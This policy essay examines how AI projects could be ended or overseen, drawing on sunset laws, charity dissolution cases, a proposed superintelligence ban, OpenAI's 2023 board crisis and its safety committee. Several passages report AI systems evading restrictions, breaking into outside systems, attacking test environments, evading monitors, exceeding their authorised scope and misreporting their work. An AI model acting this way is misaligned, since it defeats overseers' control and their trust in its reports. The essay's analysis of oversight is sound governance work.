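The record of state sunset laws suggests that renewal easily becomes routine. Quandt recommends intensive reviews, a vote on every renewal and a ban on automatic extensions. Colorado's rule for advisory committees is one to avoid. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*, a new committee lasts at most ten years unless legislators continue it, but after its first review they can continue it indefinitely. The rules for an AI project could instead require a new safety case at each renewal and limit the number of renewals.

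Frequent renewals are more likely to become routine, but long intervals are a poor fit for AI. Texas normally reviews an agency every 12 years, and the process takes almost two years from the agency's self-evaluation to the Legislature's debate. An AI developer may release several models in that time, so the reviewers could be judging systems that the company no longer sells. A yearly review of a few specific questions would probably work better than an exhaustive review once a decade.

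With a fixed deadline, lobbyists also know when to act. During the 2014–15 review of the Texas health department, the commission received about 2,500 public comments on proposals to deregulate or transfer licensing programmes. Licence holders have a direct interest in such decisions, and an AI company facing closure would have far more at stake. Licata also feared that legislators would trade votes to save their favourite agencies, and that agencies would avoid controversial decisions before a review. An AI regulator might hesitate to halt a major company's model a few months before the vote on its own renewal.

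As a partial safeguard against lobbying, Texas requires that the commission's public members not be paid lobbyists for professions or organisations connected with an agency under review, or hold large stakes in the businesses that agency regulates. The commission also accepts confidential comments, which could help in AI because staff could report problems to the reviewers without their managers knowing. Neither measure would stop a company from lobbying the legislators who make the final decision.

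Problems of timing are harder to solve. Licata pointed out that an agency working on a long-term problem may have little to show when its review comes, and that a scandal just before the vote could end an agency that had done well for years. In AI, a renewal date might fall during an emergency, when the overseers are too busy to argue for renewal, or in a quiet period just before a dangerous advance, when legislators think they no longer need the overseers.

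The overseers' term should therefore last well beyond the project's, so that they can supervise its wind-down and keep its models secure. The developer should also face an early review if its models reach dangerous capabilities before the renewal date. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a related idea, in which crossing a capability threshold would trigger a one-month pause and an international convention.

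An emergency extension would be useful too, but the project's managers would probably ask for one every time. An extension should therefore cover only the wind-down, under the overseers' control, and not the training of new models. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) concluded that temporary laws should be the rule in certain areas of policy, despite their "potential political dark side". Permission to train the most powerful models is a good candidate for a temporary law, because the facts that justified it one year may have changed by the next. The case for a fixed end date is much weaker for the body that checks those models.

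## The view that courts and public officials should decide, as in charity law

A company can usually amend an end date in its own charter, and legislators often renew a public body out of habit. Some people therefore want a court, an attorney general or a regulator to decide whether a project should end, rather than anyone who depends on it.

Insiders can be biased for or against closing a project. Directors may keep a dangerous project going because they have spent years on it, or close a sound one because they have fallen out with the staff and received a good offer for the building. If the project is a charity, they are also making decisions about money that donors gave for a purpose and that the directors only look after.

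Few outsiders have a financial reason to watch a charity. Shareholders who think directors are wasting a company's assets can vote against them or sell their shares, but a charity has no shareholders. New York courts give this as their reason for supervising certain nonprofit contracts but not those of ordinary companies. Rosenblatt (2004), in *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp*, describes one such check, which requires some nonprofits to get a judge's approval before they sell the bulk of their assets.

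The argument applies to AI because the public bears much of the risk from a powerful model and has no vote in the company that builds it. Charity law already makes officials responsible for protecting the public's interest, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware relied on that law when they negotiated with OpenAI.

### How a charity dissolves

The details vary between American states, but a charity that wants to close usually goes through these steps:

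1. The board votes for a plan of dissolution. If the charity has voting members, they normally vote too.
2. The charity notifies the state's attorney general, who represents the public's interest in charitable property. In New York, a charity that still has assets needs the attorney general or a court to approve its plan. In California, it needs either the attorney general's written waiver of objections or a court order before it distributes what is left.
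3. The charity pays its debts and deals separately with any gifts that donors made on special conditions.
4. It transfers the remainder to another charity, or to a government for a public purpose. Federal tax rules require this of tax-exempt charities.
5. It files its final papers with the state and the tax authorities.

In the review, the attorney general mainly checks where the property goes. An official satisfied that it will reach a suitable charity has little reason to ask whether the work should have ended.

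An attorney general who wants to close a charity against its board's wishes normally has to sue. New York's attorney general did so in 2020, accusing executives of the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit chartered in the state, of spending its money on themselves. In 2022, Justice Joel Cohen threw out the request to dissolve the association. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had mainly harmed the association and its members rather than the public, and that milder remedies could deal with it. An AI charity whose models endangered the public would be a better candidate for forced dissolution than one whose executives misused its money.

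In England and Wales, the Charity Commission, a government regulator, supervises charities. If the Commission has opened a formal inquiry and found misconduct or mismanagement, it can sometimes direct a charity to wind up without first going to court. A charity that winds up pays its debts and passes whatever is left to similar charitable purposes.

### When a purpose fails

A charity's work can end when the charity closes, or when a court decides that its purpose has failed and redirects its property under the doctrine of cy-près. The tests are in section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have enacted in some version. Montana Code Annotated's *Cy pres* (2023) has the standard wording, which lets a court act if a charitable purpose becomes "unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful".

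| Test | An ordinary charity | An AI charity |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | A scholarship fund excludes applicants by race | Congress bans the systems that the charity exists to build |
| Impracticable | A bequest is too small to run the hospital it was meant for | The charity cannot afford the computers it needs |
| Impossible | A fund supports patients with a disease that no longer exists | The charity exists to improve one model, and every copy is gone |
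| Wasteful | A village school has far more income than it can use | The charity spends billions reproducing a model that others give away |

If a purpose meets one of these tests, the court can change or end the trust, but the property must still serve the founder's charitable aims.

The founder can sometimes override this rule by naming somebody other than a charity to receive the property. Utah Code's *Cy pres* includes this exception. In the model law, it applies only if the property returns to a founder who is still alive, or if the trust is less than 21 years old. Most AI organisations are younger than that, so a founder could use such a clause to profit if the purpose fails. Tax rules prevent this in a tax-exempt charity.

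Section 413 does not mention a purpose the charity has already achieved, but another section of the model law ends a trust once it has no purpose left to achieve. PTM Legal's *Fla. Stat. 736.04113 Commentary to Florida Trust Code* explains that a purpose is fulfilled when the founder's intent has been fully carried out. This is easy to judge for a trust that pays for a bridge but much harder for one that promises to make AGI benefit everyone, because nobody can be sure the benefits will last.

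None of the American tests directly addresses whether the work has become dangerous. Florida's code comes closest, because it lets a court modify a trust if following its terms would defeat one of its main purposes in circumstances the founder did not foresee. Suppose a founder told a charity to protect the public by training ever more capable models, and the training itself became the main danger to the public. The trustees could ask the court to remove the instruction to train models while keeping the aim of protecting the public.

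English law addresses harm more explicitly. Under the Charities Act 2011, property can go to a new purpose if the old one has stopped being charitable because it is "useless or harmful to the community". Trustees must seek a new use for the property when the old purpose meets the Act's conditions. An English board that concluded its AI research was harmful would therefore have a legal reason to raise the matter itself.

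A court is unlikely to redirect property merely because it could do more good elsewhere. In the 1980s, the San Francisco Foundation asked to spend a large bequest outside Marin County, a wealthy area the donor had chosen, because other places had greater needs. A California court refused. By the same reasoning, the trustees of an AI charity could not abandon its research just because they had come to think that buying malaria nets would do more good.

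An attorney general can go to court to enforce a charitable trust, but a non-charitable purpose trust depends on its enforcer. Under the Uniform Trust Code, property such a trust does not need normally goes back to the founder or the founder's heirs. Delaware instead applies cy-près, which lets a court redirect the property to a similar purpose. If the purpose of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust failed, a judge redirecting its special stock would in effect be choosing who appoints most of the board of a leading AI company.

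### The hospital that a court kept open

In 1999, a New York court stopped a charity's board from giving up its main work. Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital treated patients, taught doctors and did research. The board wanted to sell the hospital's buildings to a cancer centre and a property developer, and open outpatient centres instead. It needed the court's permission for the sale under section 511 of the state's nonprofit law. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer*, Judge Fried had to decide whether the terms were fair and reasonable and whether the sale would further the hospital's purposes. After a thirteen-day hearing, Fried found that the sale failed this test.

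The price was one reason for doubt. According to Quimbee's *Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, a case summary for law students, the board had agreed to sell property worth between $46 million and $55 million for $41 million.

The board had also reached its decision in a way that favoured a sale. LexPlug's *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer* recounts that the hospital's doctors sent the board a memorandum in October 1998 describing a crisis. The board's president threatened to sell the hospital if the doctors gave him "a hard time". Three months later, the cancer centre made an unsolicited offer. The board then hired an investment bank to advise on strategy and promised it a fee of 1% if a sale went through ($410,000 at the agreed price). The bank therefore had a reason to recommend a sale over a merger with another hospital.

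The directors do not seem to have enriched themselves. Becker's ASC's *The Tax-Exempt Board Fiduciary Duties in the Context of Evaluating Strategic Alternatives* stresses that the court faulted them on their "duties of obedience" to the hospital's charitable purposes, not for self-dealing or for missing the highest bidder. This strengthens the case for outside review, because a conflict-of-interest rule that covered only personal gain could have missed the problem.

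LexPlug draws the lesson that a board should give up its mission only as a last resort. This board had alternatives. Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH’s charitable mission* (2000) reported that about six organisations were interested in taking over or merging with the hospital, and that the board now had to choose the offer that best reflected the mission. The hospital later became part of Lenox Hill Hospital and continued to treat patients.

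The failed sale also had a cost, because the hospital had promised to reimburse the developer for up to $800,000 of expenses if the court refused permission. Rosenblatt was still dealing with that promise in 2004. An AI charity should be careful about signing a similar contract for its models, because the more it promised to pay a buyer if the sale failed, the harder it would be for the board to change its mind.

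A board also cannot avoid review by stopping the work first. In 2022, the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, refused to let a nonprofit sell a Manhattan property after enrolment at its daycare centre there had fallen to two children and the centre had closed. The building still had to serve a charitable purpose after the project ended.

### The college that stayed open

Sweet Briar College, a women's college in rural Virginia, is a harder case, because its board said the college could not afford to continue. In March 2015 the board voted to close it that August. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Judge Disappointed that Agreement on Sweet Briar Has Not Yet Been Reached* (2015) describes several lawsuits by people who wanted to keep the college open, including former students and teachers.

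Ellen Bowyer, the attorney for the surrounding county, sued on the state's behalf to stop the closure. Nonprofit Quarterly's *VA Supreme Court Finds Circuit Court Erred* (2015) reported that she also wanted the court to appoint an outsider to examine the college's finances and take control of its business. Part of her case was that the will of the college's founder had put the property in trust.

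The distinction between a trust and a corporation mattered because the directors of an ordinary nonprofit corporation have wide discretion to close it. If Sweet Briar held its property in trust, its directors would probably have needed a court to agree that running the college had become impossible or impracticable. The local court granted only part of the temporary order Bowyer wanted, at least partly because it thought trust law could not apply to a corporation.

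On 9 June, the Supreme Court of Virginia corrected this in *Commonwealth of Virginia v. Sweet Briar Institute* (2015), holding that trust law can apply to a corporation, including a charitable one. The justices did not decide whether Sweet Briar was a trust, whether its board could close it, or whether a county attorney had the authority to sue. They extended the temporary order until 24 June and sent the case back.

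Before that date, the state's attorney general helped the two sides reach a settlement that kept the college open. A group of former students promised $12 million, the attorney general agreed to free $16 million of the endowment from donors' restrictions, and a new president and mostly new board took over.

The donors may have given so much only because the college was about to close, and the first board could not have counted on their gifts in March, so the gifts don't prove that it was wrong about the money. The settlement shows that a board should announce that it is considering closure before it votes, so that anyone with a better plan can come forward.

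### Why AI reverses the presumption

In both cases the outsiders defended the project against its own board. The court and the county attorney had good reason to favour keeping the institutions open, since patients and students would lose something if they closed and their survival did little harm to anyone else. A judge could also welcome an offer to take over the work.

A powerful AI project may endanger people who have nothing to do with it. If its board voted to close it on safety grounds, a rival might offer to take it over, hire the staff and keep training the models. A court that applied the hospital case mechanically could tell the board to consider the offer, even though the board had voted to close the project to prevent the training from continuing.

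The case law does not require a judge to do this. The hospital's purpose was to run a hospital, so selling it left that purpose unserved. If an AI charity's purpose is to protect the public from dangerous AI, closing a dangerous project serves that purpose, while selling it to a careless buyer does not. Closure is harder to justify when the charter names an activity, such as developing AGI, as the purpose and mentions safety only as a condition. A founder who wants closure to be possible should therefore state in the charter that ending the work can fulfil the purpose and that the directors need not look for a successor.

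### Where the models, contracts and shares would go

Suppose a charity trains its own AI models and its board decides to dissolve the charity. The charity's most dangerous asset is its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model or train it further.

| Asset | Where it would usually go | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
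| Model weights | To a buyer, to pay debts, or to another charity | The new owner uses them or loses control of them |
| Computing contracts | Back to the supplier, or to another customer with the supplier's consent | Another developer trains its models on the same machines |
| Shares in an AI company | To another charity | The new owner wants the company to grow |

A charity's debts to its creditors take priority over its mission. Suppose, with invented figures, that the charity owes $400 million, mostly for computing, and has $250 million in cash and shares, plus model weights it could sell for $500 million. If it sells the weights, it can pay everyone and give the remaining $350 million to another charity. If it destroys the weights, creditors receive about 63 cents for each dollar they are owed, and they would ask a court to prevent it. The board therefore needs another $150 million before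 it can destroy the weights without harming creditors. An oversight body that wants to keep this option should insist on a cash reserve that grows with the project's commitments.

Even if the charity has no debts, its directors have a duty to protect its assets, and an attorney general might object to destroying something so valuable. The directors could answer that the property exists to serve the charity's purpose and can no longer be used safely.

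It is less clear whether a court could order destruction under cy-près. Section 413 lets the court direct that property be "applied or distributed", and deleting a file is arguably neither. A judge might find it easier to forbid any transfer of the weights, or to approve a plan by the directors to delete them. There is some precedent for an official order to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, required the photo company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. But the commission alleged that Everalbum had misled its users, not that the models were too dangerous to exist.

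A court could more easily order the model's weights transferred than destroyed. The tax rules allow a dissolving charity to give property to a government for a public purpose, so the weights could go to a national laboratory that kept them offline for researchers, who might need them to find out why a model had behaved dangerously. But a later government could decide to use the model, so transfer is safer than destruction only if the recipient is trustworthy and likely to remain so.

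Either order would be hard to enforce. A cloud supplier or business partner might have a copy of the weights, and anyone who had stolen a copy would ignore the court. The judge would need technical experts to trace the copies and check that they were gone. If the charity had already published the weights, as the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo models, no court could recall them.

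Charity law covers less of OpenAI than this example suggests. If the Foundation dissolved, its shares would pass to other charitable uses, but the models would stay with the operating company. A new owner might not keep the shares for long. Under federal tax law, a private foundation and its insiders can generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. A foundation that receives more as a gift normally has five years to sell the excess.

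### A law that would end projects

Legislators can end a kind of project whatever its owner's legal form. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and a new federal department would supervise the destruction of any such system. The definition covers AI that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some of today's models arguably do. It also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

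The bill would also impose a moratorium. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop at once. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, at about twice that amount. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

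Officials could also dissolve a company that broke the rules. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk says includes the loss of the company's charter. People could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors do not explain in their summary who would receive a dissolved company's other models, so a competitor might still be able to buy them.

The sponsors argue that a law is needed because developers have not acted on their promises to stop. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and argues that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. That is too sweeping, since OpenAI's safety committee has delayed releases. But delaying a release is much less than halting development,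 which is what the companies described, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do.

Critics object that the bill would end far more than superintelligence, because it would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one listed trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the bill's sponsors have said today's models can automate research. Since the bill forbids even possessing such a system, companies might have to delete or alter models that millions of people use. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

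Reason is right that this makes the pause look more like a termination. The sponsors could reply that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might keep a modified model. But nobody can reliably remove a model's ability to do AI research while leaving its other skills intact. A clearer bill would specify which existing systems companies must give up and which they can keep.

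If Congress passed the Act, building superintelligence would become an unlawful purpose, and a court could redirect the assets of a charity that existed to do it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement.

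Other lawmakers have suggested less drastic powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (July 2026). A 2025 Senate bill (text on congress.wiki) would have asked officials to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. Nationalisation would settle who received the weights, but the project could continue under the government.

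### Are officials any better placed to decide?

Officials often act late because they usually depend on the company for information, and the company may not have it. In July 2026, according to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had got onto the internet and coordinated to break its restrictions. Nobody in government could have responded before then. A duty to report incidents, such as the one in the Kill Switch Act, would help only after the company had noticed the problem.

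Courts can move quickly once somebody brings them a case. C-VILLE Weekly's *Supreme Court ruling opens door for new leadership at Sweet Briar* reported that Virginia's justices ruled less than two business days after an accelerated hearing. They also extended the temporary order, which kept the college from closing before a court had decided the main dispute. In an AI case, a judge could similarly order the company to stop training and forbid it to sell or delete anything until the court had heard the evidence. This would protect the public and keep the decision reversible.

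A judge's lack of expertise matters more for some decisions than for others. The judge in the hospital case did not need to know how to treat an eye disease. He could compare the price with the valuations, look at how the board had paid its adviser and ask what else it had considered. A judge could examine an AI board's decision in a similar way. But if two groups of experts disagree about whether a model would escape human control, good procedure will not settle the question, and the judge will have to choose between them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give its department a board of independent scientific advisers, which seems better suited than a court to make that judgement.

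Officials also have their own motives. The Act would create a cabinet department whose head would answer to the president. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A department head who agreed would have reason to approve almost anything an American company wanted to build. Another might refuse a charter to a company that had criticised the president. Sanders told Cappelletti he thought Trump was mainly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

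Sweet Briar suggests a partial remedy. The state's attorney general had argued against the county attorney's position on trust law, and C-VILLE Weekly called the ruling a rebuke of the attorney general's arguments. If he had been the only official able to take the question to court, the justices might never have heard it. An AI law could likewise let several officials, such as a federal regulator and the attorneys general of the states where the company operates, ask a court to end a project. It would have to state their authority clearly, because Virginia's justices never decided whether the county attorney had any. Giving several officials this power would also lead to more lawsuits against projects that deserve to continue, so the law should require an official to show evidence of danger before a court halts a project for long.

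## What happened when AI oversight bodies opposed a project

A company's own oversight body usually can't punish people who disobey it, as a court can, so it needs staff, suppliers and investors to go along with its decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but had to take him back within five days.

### OpenAI's board and the move to Microsoft

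The board then had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, were outsiders. Microsoft and the other investors had no seat or vote on the board. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders used their four-vote majority to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove Brockman as chairman.

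Toner explained the vote in a 2024 interview, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). For instance, the directors had learned from Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT. Toner also said that Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the interview.

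The directors expected Altman to fight back if he heard about the vote, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. The secrecy made the vote possible but left them without allies afterwards. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the staff no examples. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had never met.

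Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, partly as computing power. Robison reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, immediately began working to reinstate Altman and used this support as leverage. On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter that called on the board to resign and threatened to follow the two men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

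When the directors voted, they thought they were choosing who would run OpenAI. The letter changed the outcomes open to them.

| What the staff do | Where the research continues | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under a new chief executive | OpenAI | The existing nonprofit board |
| Leave for Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's directors, who answer to its shareholders |
| Stay because Altman returns | OpenAI | A new nonprofit board |

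The directors wanted the first outcome, and the staff refused it. If the directors had held out, they would have kept OpenAI's name and contracts but lost most of the people who did the work. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, except for AGI, and it owned the computers. The researchers could probably have resumed much of their work within months, without a nonprofit overseeing them. Even a director who thought the research was dangerous would have had little reason to prefer this to Altman's return.

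The threat to leave may have been partly a bluff. Employees were about to sell some of their OpenAI shares to investors at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and those shares would have lost most of their value if everyone had left. Some of those who signed probably wanted their old jobs back rather than new ones at Microsoft. Toner has said that many employees were afraid to go against Altman, and that they had heard only two options, his return or the end of OpenAI. But the directors could have tested the threat only by letting the staff leave, and the planned share sale gave employees a strong reason to want the dispute over quickly.

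Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chairman, along with Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary. In a partial win for the old directors, Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024, and the new board commissioned an outside review of his dismissal. The review concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, which fits Toner's account that the problem was trust.

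Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One badly prepared dismissal is weak evidence for a rule about every company. A board with written evidence, a successor ready to start and an explanation for the staff might have kept enough people to carry on. But it would still have faced Microsoft's offer, and better preparation would not have affected the licence or the computers.

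An oversight body can deal with some of this in advance. When its company contracts with a large supplier, the body can insist that the supplier's licence lapses if the body ends the project on safety grounds. It can do much less about staff, because California generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

The board had also depended on Altman for most of its information about the company. Departing employees could have been another source, but under OpenAI's exit agreements they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he gave up his shares rather than accept it. An oversight body that wants its own evidence should check what the company makes people sign when they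 leave.

### What OpenAI's safety committee has done

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model but cannot dismiss anyone, so its power is narrower than the one the old board used. According to SecurityWeek, it has four members, and its chair, Zico Kolter, thinks its remit covers everything from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

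Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally delayed models, which is the best evidence that it uses this power. It is hard to tell how much resistance the committee could overcome, because by Kolter's account nobody resisted. Managers may have accepted the delays because they knew the committee could halt the release anyway, or because they agreed with it. The committee may also have asked only for delays it expected to get.

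In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation in late June but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee at the time, so it is unclear whether the committee had a chance to intervene.

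The committee's role after the disclosure is a little clearer. OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, and that staff were briefing it regularly on new security controls and their effects. The company also promised to go through the completed review with the committee. A few days later, a spokesperson repeated that the committee was overseeing the review, in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). These statements describe the committee receiving reports and supervising an inquiry, which matters but is different from stopping the work. None of them describes an order from the committee.

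### The partial pause before GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI then slowed some of its most advanced research because of the July incident and, separately, because the hacking ability of Astra, a model under development, might reach the "critical" level in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

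OpenAI announced the concern about Astra on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It gave more detail on the slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and on the restart in *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| Just after the incident | Paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one |
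| Over the following weeks | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Still holding back its largest planned training run, and many Astra workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed Astra's critical rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
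| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

(In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards it for good results.)

OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the pause could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

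The pause was also limited. OpenAI kept training at a smaller scale, and moved its safety research to the new secure environments first so that this work could resume sooner. The large training run restarted three weeks after the first public warning about Astra, and GPT-6 Astra came out six days later. Some smaller experiments were still on hold at the start of September.

It is unclear whether the committee had any part in these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". OpenAI's public statements on Astra between 7 August and 3 September do not mention the committee. It may have approved the restart and the release in private, but in the published account, managers paused their own project and then decided that it could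 continue.

The framework also gave the committee few specific requirements to hold those managers to. It required safeguards during development for any model at the critical level but did not specify them. OpenAI had planned to update the document before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Not For Private Gain complains that the company therefore had to improvise its safeguards. The stopping rule did halt some of the work when Astra crossed the threshold. But the company had to write the conditions for restarting during the pause, and the people writing them had reasons to want the pause to end.

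OpenAI's own tests produced evidence both for and against releasing Astra. The company set traps to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of the tests when it ran without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. A reasonable committee could have approved the release on this evidence or asked for more time. OpenAI has not published any assessment by the committee.

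Later that month, OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported what it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month.

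Cancelling a model that was nearly ready is a stronger step than delaying one, although the company could keep the model and continue its research. The cancellation is also some evidence that a developer will not always find a reason to proceed. The explanation came from the company's own safety staff, so the decision does not show that the committee can overrule managers. The committee's power may still have helped, because managers have less reason to push for a release they expect the committee to block. After the events of the summer, another incident would also have badly damaged OpenAI.

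If managers ever refused, the committee would need the support of the Foundation's directors. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market in September 2026. At least three of them, including D'Angelo, run companies that are major OpenAI customers. Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation and the company, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He might therefore hesitate to back the nonprofit's committee against the company.

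### When Google's staff opposed the overseers

Google's external council never opposed a project, though people often mention it as a failed attempt at AI oversight. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019. Its eight outside members had no power over any product and were to meet four times that year to advise on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one council member, Kay Coles James, the head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, announced that he would not serve. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting. The company told the news site Vox that the council could not work as intended.

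The same workforce had already ended a project without help from any oversight body. In 2018, thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google then decided not to renew its contract. Its employees had no formal vote on the contract or the council, but the company needed them, as OpenAI needed its staff in 2023. An oversight body may therefore be able to do more than its legal powers suggest if staff respect it, but may not last long enough to use those powers if they distrust it.

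### Axon's board and the armed drones

Axon, which makes police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 that could only advise. In 2019 the board recommended against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature at that stage. The advice was fairly easy to follow because it meant giving up a possible product rather than one that customers already relied on.

In 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a small trial of Taser-equipped drones with police forces, and a majority voted against it. Then, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to put such drones in schools, along with a network of surveillance cameras. Nine members of the board decided to resign. On 5 June, Axon said it was pausing the project. Smith said he had meant to start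 a discussion.

The board's advice had not stopped Smith, but he paused the plan within days once most of the board was leaving. Resignations put pressure on a company through publicity, so their effect depends on the members' reputations outside it. It is hard to tell how much the resignations influenced his decision, because many other people were criticizing the plan at the same time. Axon also had little to lose by pausing, because it had no armed drone on sale and could keep selling its other products.

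The members could use this threat only once. After resigning, they could no longer ask Axon whether the project was still paused, and the company chose their replacements. Overseers considering resigning over a project could first ask for a written commitment on what would have to happen before work resumed and who would check.

### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

The city of Amsterdam ended an AI system called Smart Check after testing it, with much less conflict. The system was meant to flag welfare applications for officials to investigate for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed its history in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

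The city took more care than most. It used a model whose reasoning officials could inspect, tested it for bias, and consulted outside experts and the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people who receive benefits. The council's members objected to the project itself because they did not want software to treat applicants as suspects, but the city went ahead with it.

An early version of the system wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers adjusted the training data to correct this, and in 2023 the city tried the system on real applications. In that trial, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of welfare, ended the project.

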